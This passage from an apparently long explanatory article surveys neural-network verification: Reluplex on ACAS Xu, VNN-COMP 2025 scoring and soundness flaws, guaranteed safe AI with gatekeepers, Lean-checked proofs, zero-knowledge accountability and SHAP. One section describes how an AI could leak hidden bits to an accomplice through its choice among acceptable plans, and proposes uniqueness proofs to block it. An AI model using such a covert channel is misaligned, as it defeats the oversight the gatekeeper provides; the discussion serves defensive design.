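If at least one part is true, the inner sum is 1 or more and $c$ is 1. If p and q are false and r is true, the sum and $c$ are both 0. The network adds the results of all $n$ clauses, and the total reaches $n$ only if every clause is true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach $n$ would also quickly solve 3-SAT, which is NP-hard.

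Network inputs can also be fractions, so the construction must exclude values such as 0.5. Two extra units can measure the distance of an input $p$ from one half, as $\max(0, p - \tfrac12) + \max(0, \tfrac12 - p)$, and the condition can require this distance to be $\tfrac12$, which is true only for 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues use a similar pair of units, but the condition they state also allows 0.5. This slip is easy to fix and doesn't change the result.

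### The collision-avoidance networks

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and Katz and colleagues wanted to see how a verifier would perform on networks that might be used in practice. They chose a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks could replace the table using less than 3 megabytes.

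Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. Six hidden layers with 300 units in total produce a score for each of five outputs: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The output with the lowest score becomes the advice. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points.

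Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It starts with values that violate some of the constraints and corrects them one at a time. It temporarily allows a unit's output to differ from what its input should produce, and splits the unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five corrections have failed to remove the mismatch. After splits on about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the units' values often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

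Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on one. The times below are totals over the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unanswered | 110 h |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 h |
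| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 h |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 h |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 h |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 h |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unanswered | – |
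| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: "clear" or weak left | 1 | refuted | 11 h |
| 9. Intruder near, previous advice weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 h |
| 10. Intruder far away, tested on another network: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 h |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 cases, refuted 36 and timed out on 5. For property 1 it made about 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than the $2^{300}$ pieces that 300 units could in theory require.

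Property 2 was refuted, but Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so "clear" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Choosing the right property is a separate problem from checking it. The check of property 8 exposed a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

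The proofs cover precise and sometimes narrow ranges of inputs. In property 3, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more. The proofs cover only the network's advice, so they don't show that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision. To prove that, a verifier has to model the aircraft's movements together with the network. A separate contest, ARCH-COMP, has a category for such combined systems, and Sasaki et al. reported on that category in 2026.

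Katz and colleagues also tested robustness, the property that small changes to a given input do not change the network's advice. For one input, they found a counterexample when each value could change by up to 0.05 (on the network's own scale) and proved that none exists within 0.025. For another, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 but 4 hours for changes of up to 0.1. Many later studies check this kind of property in image classifiers, where the input is the pixels of one photograph.

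### The yearly competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe that year's edition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. A benchmark is a set of related tasks, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it.

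A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it runs out of time. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. The organisers rescale the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100.

For most tasks, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If the output breaks the condition, every tool that declared the property proved is wrong. This rule is sensible, but a tool that gives a false proof is not penalised if no competitor finds a counterexample.

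The organisers published two sets of scores for the regular track. In the strict set, a counterexample had to break the condition with no tolerance when the organisers reran it. The tolerant set also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. The error counts include reported violations without a usable counterexample.

| Tool | Strict score | Errors | Tolerant score | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
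| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 | 1,600.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 | 1,360.1 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 | 1,218.5 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 954.6 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 697.3 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 529.0 | 437 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, came from a team led from the University of Illinois. Its tolerant score is the maximum, so no tool beat it on any of the 16 benchmarks. It settled 2,575 tasks, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on one method, which combines linear relaxation on graphics processors with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN also adjusts the straight lines in its relaxation to make the final bound as tight as possible.

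SobolBox finished last but still scored 529 points despite 437 errors. It samples inputs and refines the extreme ones, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as high-confidence but unsound. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, its errors brought its score to −54,170, which the organisers counted as 0. A tool can therefore lose no more than one benchmark's points to the heavy penalty, however many false proofs it produces there.

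Progress since 2017 is easiest to see on the ACAS Xu networks, which are still in the competition. Three tools settled all 186 tasks, each within 116 seconds, including those that Reluplex could not finish. Part of the gain must come from faster hardware. Engineers can now also run these proofs from commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example that has come with the company's tools since its first release of 2026.

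### How large are the networks?

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters. The largest network in the 2025 competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 tasks for that network, 17 of them with a proof.

This doesn't mean that every property of a network that size can be verified. The properties ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and within a small region of inputs, most units are always on or always off. Another benchmark tests whether a robot still recognises an object when the robot's camera moves, and one example of the movement is a hundredth of a millimetre.

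The type of network matters too. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a unit with one bend. The 2025 competition included two transformers for classifying small images, with at most 76,000 parameters each. The designers had made them shallow and narrow and replaced one of their standard components to make verification easier, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The task was to prove that the classification stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255. α,β-CROWN managed this for 125 of 200 cases, and the next best tool for 83. (The designers had removed the cases that a basic method could prove, so the full set would look better.)

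*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) suggests a large gain on these transformers. In under 1.5 seconds each, one tool proved at least a dozen cases that no other tool settled. It also needed less than 1.5 seconds on each of four more cases that took its rivals between 5 and 68 seconds. A better method could explain this speed, but the score can't confirm that, because a proof that only one tool finds counts as correct unless a rival produces a counterexample. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warned that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

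None of the 25 benchmarks of 2025 contains a model that writes text. The closest is safeNLP, which uses sentences from a collection of people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot and a collection of medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units sorts the lists into two classes. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings and drew a box around the resulting lists. The verifier must prove that the small network puts every point in the box into the right class.

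α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these tasks, and the property was false in 647. The proofs cover only the small network. They guarantee nothing about the language model that produced the numbers, or about a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box. Kaulen and colleagues' report cites some early research on verifying text classifiers, but the competition offers nothing comparable for a chatbot with billions of parameters. Its designers would also need a precise condition for an acceptable answer, which is much harder to write than "the class stays the same".

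### Rounding errors

The proof that $y \le 1$ used exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A claim that the output is at most 0.6 would be true only for the second order. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders.

Rounding errors can make a verifier give a wrong answer. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness. The 130 results are therefore proofs only if rounding errors did not make the search go wrong.

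Rounding can also make the network behave differently from the formula that the verifier analysed. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs broke a property on one machine but not on another. This is why the organisers published two sets of scores.

Both the strict and the tolerant scores have flaws. One benchmark consisted of 200 tasks with classifiers for small photographs. NNV declared 190 of the properties proved, and α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29. These add up to 219, so the tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 tasks. Under strict scoring, both still received full credit and NNV came first. Under tolerant scoring, NNV lost 150 points for each of 19 errors and dropped to last place. The false proofs may come from a method NNV has for larger networks, which is based on conformal prediction and gives only probabilistic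 guarantees. The tolerant scores look more believable here, but tolerant scoring can also penalize a correct proof when another tool's counterexample only nearly breaks the condition.

### Testing the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and can also contain ordinary bugs. The only way to catch a false proof directly is to test the verifier on tasks with known answers. One 2025 benchmark did this using the translation from 3-SAT, with 50 puzzles that have a solution and 50 that don't. NeuralSAT, CORA and α,β-CROWN got all 100 right, while SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers.

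In another benchmark, SoundnessBench, the designers had planted a hard-to-find counterexample in each of the 50 tasks, so a tool that declared a property proved probably had a bug. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample every time. NeuralSAT found 30 and declared 12 of the properties proved, and CORA found none and declared 18 proved. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed this benchmark, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks, but the other two tools' 30 proofs were still false. Strict scoring did not count them as wrong, presumably because the counterexamples did not reproduce exactly on the organisers' machine. Kaulen and colleagues say they will look into using the known answers in future competitions.

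NeuralSAT and CORA were among the stronger entries, placing second and fourth overall. A user should treat a "proved" result from one verifier as strong evidence, and preferably run a second tool that works differently.

### Proofs that a second program can check

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. When a verifier answers "proved", it provides no evidence unless it also writes out its reasoning as a certificate for a separate program to check. This checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it doesn't have to search for a proof.

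For the network with two hidden units, the certificate could consist of the two upper lines and an instruction to add them. The checker confirms that each line lies on or above its unit's graph at −1, 0 and 1, which is enough because the graph is straight between those points. It then adds the lines and checks that $x$ cancels. For a proof by branch and bound, the certificate lists the splits and gives a similar calculation for every piece. Such a calculation always exists when linear constraints have no solution, because some weighted sum of them produces a contradiction such as $1 \le 0$.

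Katz and colleagues proposed such certificates in 2017. They also proposed searching in fast rounded arithmetic and then repeating the key steps exactly. Certificates can become long. For property 1, with 37,000 splits per network, the checker would have to go through tens of thousands of pieces. Research on producing certificates is growing, and Kaulen and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require one for every "proved" answer in the competition. In 2025 the organisers still took such answers on trust when no rival objected.

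Even a checked certificate applies only to the network that the verifier analysed, which usually has exact arithmetic. The guarantee extends to a network running on an aircraft's processor only if the proof allows for the largest rounding error that processor can make. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds take rounding into account. A simpler precaution is to prove a slightly stronger claim than necessary, for instance that $y$ is at most 0.99 when the limit is 1, but this is safe only if someone has shown that rounding can't raise $y$ by more than 0.01.

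## What does a proof about an AI system leave open?

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, even if its certificate has been checked and it fully accounts for rounding. For image classifiers, that property is usually robustness, meaning that small changes to the pixels do not change the label. A verifier may well prove this for a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign. Even when the label is right, the proof covers only that photograph and its near-copies, not the same person in a different coat or at dusk.

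Carmakers want a network that recognises pedestrians, but a verifier can't check that without the definition of a pedestrian that no engineer could write.

### Writing down the wrong thing

A precise specification can still miss its purpose. Suppose the lender uses savings as a proxy for likelihood of repayment, and a verifier has proved that its neural network approves everyone with savings of at least 20,000. B, who has 5,000, borrows 15,000 from a relative for a week and applies again. The network approves the loan, as the proof guarantees, although B is no more likely to repay it than before.

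*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) connects this problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. An AI system that plans well can exploit a proxy much more thoroughly than B did. The paper concludes that a specification may have to be very accurate to be safe to use with such a system.

Some specifications become easier to write for a larger system. Nobody can specify what counts as a pedestrian in pixels, but "the car never hits anyone" is fairly clear. The proof then has to cover the brakes, the road surface and the way people step off kerbs, as well as the network. (The ACAS Xu proofs avoided this difficulty by covering only the advice and not the flight.)

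### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of high-risk AI to take on this larger task. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

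For an AI system that manages an electricity grid, the world model would contain equations for the current in each line, with ranges for demand and weather. The specification might require that the chance of overloading any line in the next hour stay below one in a million. Whenever the AI proposes a switching plan, the verifier tries to prove that the plan meets this requirement. A program called a gatekeeper carries out only plans with a valid proof, and otherwise hands control to a simpler backup system.

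In this arrangement, the verifier only has to analyse the plan, so the network that produced it can be arbitrarily large and opaque.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide:

| Part | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that experts have audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
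| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated searches for failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" lists eleven levels of verification and counts only the top three as strong guarantees. These include proven upper limits on the probability of failure, so a "guaranteed" system may still fail.

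They argue that all this effort is justified because testers can miss serious failures, especially ones that someone is deliberately looking for. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

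$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so short plans get much better guarantees than long ones. The value of $\epsilon$ has to come from observing the world.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* responds in particular to Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson doubts that anyone will soon obtain strong proofs about the physical world. His main example is a DNA synthesis machine that comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. He argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body at the molecular level.

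Ammann replies that the model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. A model that puts tomorrow's temperature below 50 degrees is imprecise, but it may be all a safety proof needs. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she suggests comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus is harmless, and the proof doesn't require simulating a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

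This is a good answer to the demand for precision, but Ammann admits that the full scheme is too hard for current methods. The scheme also assumes that viruses have no other way into a cell, which is a claim about biology that a verifier can't prove.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposes a more modest plan for DNA machines. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make any others. This looks much more feasible because it leaves the board to answer the hard question of which sequences are safe.

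Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if AI can predict the world well enough for that, accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a guarantee has to cover every plan that the gatekeeper might let through. Humans may also be unable to audit the attacker's model.

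Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem without solving it, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software, and would rather researchers spent the time working out what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people inspect them. That is a fair reply, but the assumptions may still be false.

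In the discussion under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the proposal "vaporware". He thinks monitoring systems while they run is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful to them, because the guarantee holds only while the world behaves as the model allows, and a monitor can check whether it does. When the observations no longer fit the model, the backup controller takes over. In one design Ammann describes, the verifier only has to prove that the backup could still rescue the system over the next two steps, which also avoids the problem with long plans.

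An AI system could also meet the specification and still cause harm through its choice among acceptable plans. If a thousand plans meet the specification, the choice can carry about ten bits of hidden information to an accomplice. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the submitted plan is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then only submit that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where this requirement is too strict, the designers could cap the number of bits instead.

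She does not expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, the most widely used AI systems today, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety in it. The approach suits areas that scientists understand well and where chaos doesn't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

### A British test of the idea

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful systems should operate only behind gatekeepers.

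In November 2025 ARIA cancelled one of the main strands of its Safeguarded AI programme, which would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went to tools for writing and checking proofs instead. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

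The first applications will be in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a firewall with a proof of correctness, to protect power grids and water systems that now communicate over the internet. An earlier DARPA programme used software with such proofs, including seL4, the core of an operating system. That software withstood sustained attacks by hired testers, even aboard a manned helicopter.

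Software is the easiest place to start because a program's instructions are already a precise model of what it does. The new focus on software therefore suggests that the critics were right about how hard the physical world would be to model, at least in the near term. Ammann still wants to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices, but the programme ends in late 2027, and most of the demonstrations in its plan have yet to happen. She expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check with particular care.

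### Shorter proofs through understanding

A gatekeeper does not analyze the inside of the network. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this is unavoidable because even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which calculations a trained network performs, have explored whether understanding the network could make proofs about it shorter.

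*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies small transformers that read a list of numbers and return the largest. If the list contains four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are $64^4$ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, and requires no understanding of how it works. But each extra number in the list makes this proof 64 times as long.

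In simplified terms, a transformer divides its attention among the numbers in a list, and each number influences the answer in proportion to its share. The network can therefore find the largest number by giving it most of the attention and copying it to the output.

To prove that this works, someone first compares the shares of every pair of different numbers. The comparison may also depend on the last number in the list, where the network forms its answer, so there are $64 \times 2{,}016 = 129{,}024$ cases. Suppose the larger number always gets at least 30 times the share of the smaller one. The three other numbers then get at most a tenth as much as the largest between them, and the largest has a share of

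$$w \ge \frac{1}{1 + 3/30} \approx 0.91.$$

The second part of the proof concerns copying. Let $L$ be the smallest lead that a number would give itself over any wrong answer if it had all the attention. Let $H$ be the most that any other number could help a wrong answer if it had all the attention. The network is certain to be right if

$$wL > (1-w)H,$$

which is true here whenever $L$ is more than a tenth of $H$. Both values come from a table with 4,096 entries. Altogether, about 133,000 small calculations have replaced 16.8 million runs of the network.

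The shorter proof usually gives a weaker result. For example, the network may give 41 and 42 similar shares of attention and still answer correctly when both are in the list. The proof can't establish this from the worst case, so it has to count such lists as possible errors. It might then guarantee only 90% accuracy for a network that is almost always right. Replacing the table of shares with a general pattern, such as "attention rises steadily with the number", can shorten the proof further, but every departure from the pattern weakens the guarantee more.

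Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network led to more efficient proofs. They also used the tightness of the guarantee to judge how faithful an explanation was. A proof built on the belief that the network attends to the largest number will guarantee very little if the network does something else. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this method as a general way to grade explanations of a network's mechanism, and cites later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that also uses it.

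The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, small deviations from the explanation that follow no pattern. Suppose there are 100 of these, each at most 0.01 in size and either positive or negative. If the signs are random, the errors will mostly cancel and add up to roughly 0.1, but a proof has to cover the case where they all have the same sign and add up to 1. In a larger network, with more layers of these errors, the guarantee could easily become worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical one, though the result would no longer be a proof in the strict sense.

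The networks had a single layer and lacked components that ordinary language models have. The researchers couldn't shorten the copying part of the proof much, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs. The method is a promising way to measure understanding, but it is far from producing a proof about a chatbot.

### Checking the answer instead of the system

For some tasks, people don't need to know anything about the AI system because they can check its answer. Mathematics is the clearest example. People can write a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and any others the author has added, whether the proof came from a person, a neural network or a guess.

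In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a proof in Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the files had a "sorry" count of zero. In Lean, "sorry" is a placeholder that lets an author skip a step, so a count of zero means no step was skipped this way. A reader also needs to check the axioms behind each theorem, which Lean can list, because an author could assume the difficult part as an axiom without writing "sorry".

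The kernel can't tell whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that the lender never approves a person whose expenses exceed their income, and writes that income minus expenses is at least zero:

```
theorem solvent (income expenses : Nat) :
    0 ≤ income - expenses := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts this proof. But `Nat` is the type of natural numbers, which have no negatives, and Lean defines 3 − 5 in that type as 0. The theorem is true of everybody, including people deep in debt, and it doesn't mention the lender. A correct version would use integers and refer to the lender's rule.

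Research mathematics offers many more opportunities for this sort of mistake. The best-known of the ten results is a construction of a "non-sofic" group, which settles a question from 1999. If the Lean definition of "sofic" differed slightly from the one mathematicians use, the kernel would accept a correct proof about some other property. Someone who knows the field has to read the definitions and the final statement, but not the proof, which may be enormous. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it helped formalize the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness.

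On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection, 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Lean's kernel is good at catching sign errors, because a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before it.

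Mathematicians have to read the arguments themselves when a result has no Lean proof. OpenAI concedes that some of these results could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The company consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but this consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). The group wants AI companies to supply formal proofs whenever possible, and says people still need to understand the results and check them collectively.

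The same method works for software that an AI system writes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from the language C into Rust and proving that both versions behave alike. The old program serves as most of the specification, so no one has to write a new one. A perfect translation would also preserve the old program's mistakes, so they also require the new code to be free of certain security flaws.

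### Proving which rule the lender used

A more basic problem for B is that even if someone has proved the lender's network fair, B can't tell whether the lender actually used it. Ammann's plan for Safeguarded AI raises the same problem for people who did not produce a proof, because they need good reason to believe that it is about the system they are dealing with.

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposes using cryptography to establish procedural regularity, which means that a decision-maker applies the same rule to everyone and chose it before seeing their cases. A lender, for example, can show this without publishing its rule.

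1. Before taking applications, the lender combines its rule $r$ with a secret random number $k$ and publishes a short code, $c = H(r, k)$. The function $H$ scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work out $r$ from $c$, or find a different rule with the same code. The lender has now committed itself to the rule.
2. When B applies with the facts $x$, the lender returns its decision $y$ along with a zero-knowledge proof. This proof shows that the lender knows some $r$ and $k$ for which $H(r,k) = c$ and $r(x) = y$, but reveals nothing else about them.
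3. B checks the proof against the published code. A does the same, and if both checks succeed, the lender used the same rule for both.

Even if the lender commits itself to a terrible rule, such as refusing everyone born in March, it can prove that it followed the rule. B would learn only that the refusal was not a special exception. The method also can't show that the facts in $x$ are true, although B can confirm that they match the application.

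A lender could prove a little more about a secret rule, for example that it never uses the applicant's age. A regulator could also inspect the rule in private and approve the code $c$. Every applicant could then check that the lender was still using the approved rule, and the lender would not have to disclose it to competitors.

The main limitation is the amount of computing needed to produce a proof. The prover has to account for every step of the calculation, which is easy for a rule with three questions. A language model with ten billion parameters performs roughly ten billion multiplications for each fragment of a word it produces. Proving that it did them correctly takes far more computing than doing them, although the finished proof can be quick to check. Most zero-knowledge systems also calculate with whole numbers, so developers usually round the network's weights first, and the proof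 covers only the rounded network. Ammann writes that zero-knowledge methods need further work before they suit the scale of her programme.

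## Do explanations made after the fact describe what the model did?

A zero-knowledge proof can show B that the lender used the same network for everyone, but B still won't know why the network refused the loan. A sufficient reason would explain the refusal exactly. Computing one takes too long for most networks in use, so developers mostly rely on faster methods that probe the trained model and summarise how it responds. These methods usually produce a feature attribution, whose numbers are estimates and may not match what the model did.

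### LIME imitates the model near one case

LIME explains one decision at a time by imitating the model on similar cases.

1. Make many altered copies of the application, with some of its facts changed at random.
2. Run the model on every copy $z$ and record its output $f(z)$.
3. Give each copy a weight $w(z)$, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. Find the linear model $g$ that makes $\sum_z w(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$ as small as possible, and report its coefficients as the importance of each fact.

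This can be tried on A by reducing every application to three yes-or-no facts: savings of at least 20,000, a past default, and an income of at least 30,000. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. Changing only A's savings leads to a refusal, while changing only the default or only the income makes no difference. If the weights exclude every copy that differs from A in more than one fact, the linear model gives savings a coefficient of 1 and the other two facts 0, which agrees with A's sufficient reason. If all eight combinations count equally, the coefficients are 3/4 for savings, −1/4 for the default and 1/4 for income.

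Both sets of numbers correctly summarise the same rule, one over a narrow neighbourhood of A and the other over a wide one. Someone has to choose the width, and nothing in A's application shows which is right. The narrow setting also fails for C, who has no default and has enough of both income and savings. No single change gets C refused, so all three coefficients are zero, and C would conclude that none of the three factors mattered.

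### SHAP divides the output among the facts

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output.

If the three facts about A are independent and each is as likely to be true as false, the chance of approval is 5/8 before any of them is known. Learning A's income first raises the chance to 3/4. Learning about the default then lowers it to 1/2, and learning about the savings raises it to 1. The changes depend on the order in which the facts are learned, so SHAP averages them over all orders.

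| Order of learning | Savings | Default | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings, default, income | +3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings, income, default | +3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Default, savings, income | +1/2 | −1/8 | 0 |
| Default, income, savings | +1/2 | −1/8 | 0 |
| Income, savings, default | +1/4 | 0 | +1/8 |
| Income, default, savings | +1/2 | −1/4 | +1/8 |
| **Average** | **+5/12** | **−1/12** | **+1/24** |

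The three averages add up to 3/8, which is exactly the distance from the average output of 5/8 to A's output of 1.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the general formula. For a case with $d$ features, the share of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

Here $v(S)$ is the average output when only the facts in $S$ are known and the others vary. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly those in $S$ come before $j$.

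The number of subsets grows from eight for three facts to more than a thousand trillion for 50. Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley values are the solution to a weighted linear regression, much like the one in LIME. A computer can approximate that solution from a sample of the subsets. According to *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), exact calculation is infeasible, and the regression result made the method practical.

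The same thesis also gives a counterexample to a smaller claim in the theory. Shapley's division is the only one that satisfies a short list of conditions, and Lundberg and Lee claimed that one of them, symmetry, followed from another. For users, the choice of $v$ matters more than the list of conditions, because each $v$ produces its own shares. SHAP usually varies the unknown facts as if they were unrelated to the known ones. If most people with high incomes also have savings, much of the average then comes from kinds of applicants who are rare in reality, such as high earners without savings. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package that accounts for such dependence, warns that the usual version can mislead when features depend strongly on each other.

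### Shares for facts that made no difference

A's savings alone guarantee the approval, yet the default and the income get shares of −1/12 and 1/24. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, consider this a fundamental flaw. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason and irrelevant otherwise. They found decisions for which irrelevant features had non-zero Shapley values, and others for which relevant features had values of zero.

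An invented pricing rule shows both faults at once. A lender charges 4% interest to anyone with savings. Customers without savings pay 3% if they have a guarantor and 7% if they don't. Consider a customer with both savings and a guarantor, who pays 4% because of the savings alone. The average of the four possible rates is 4.5%. Learning about the savings first lowers the expected rate to 4%, and learning about the guarantor then changes nothing. Learning about the guarantor first lowers it to 3.5%, and learning about the savings then raises it to 4%. The savings lower the rate by 0.5 points in one order and raise it by 0.5 in the other, so their average share is zero. The guarantor gets the entire −0.5 points despite making no difference to this customer's rate.

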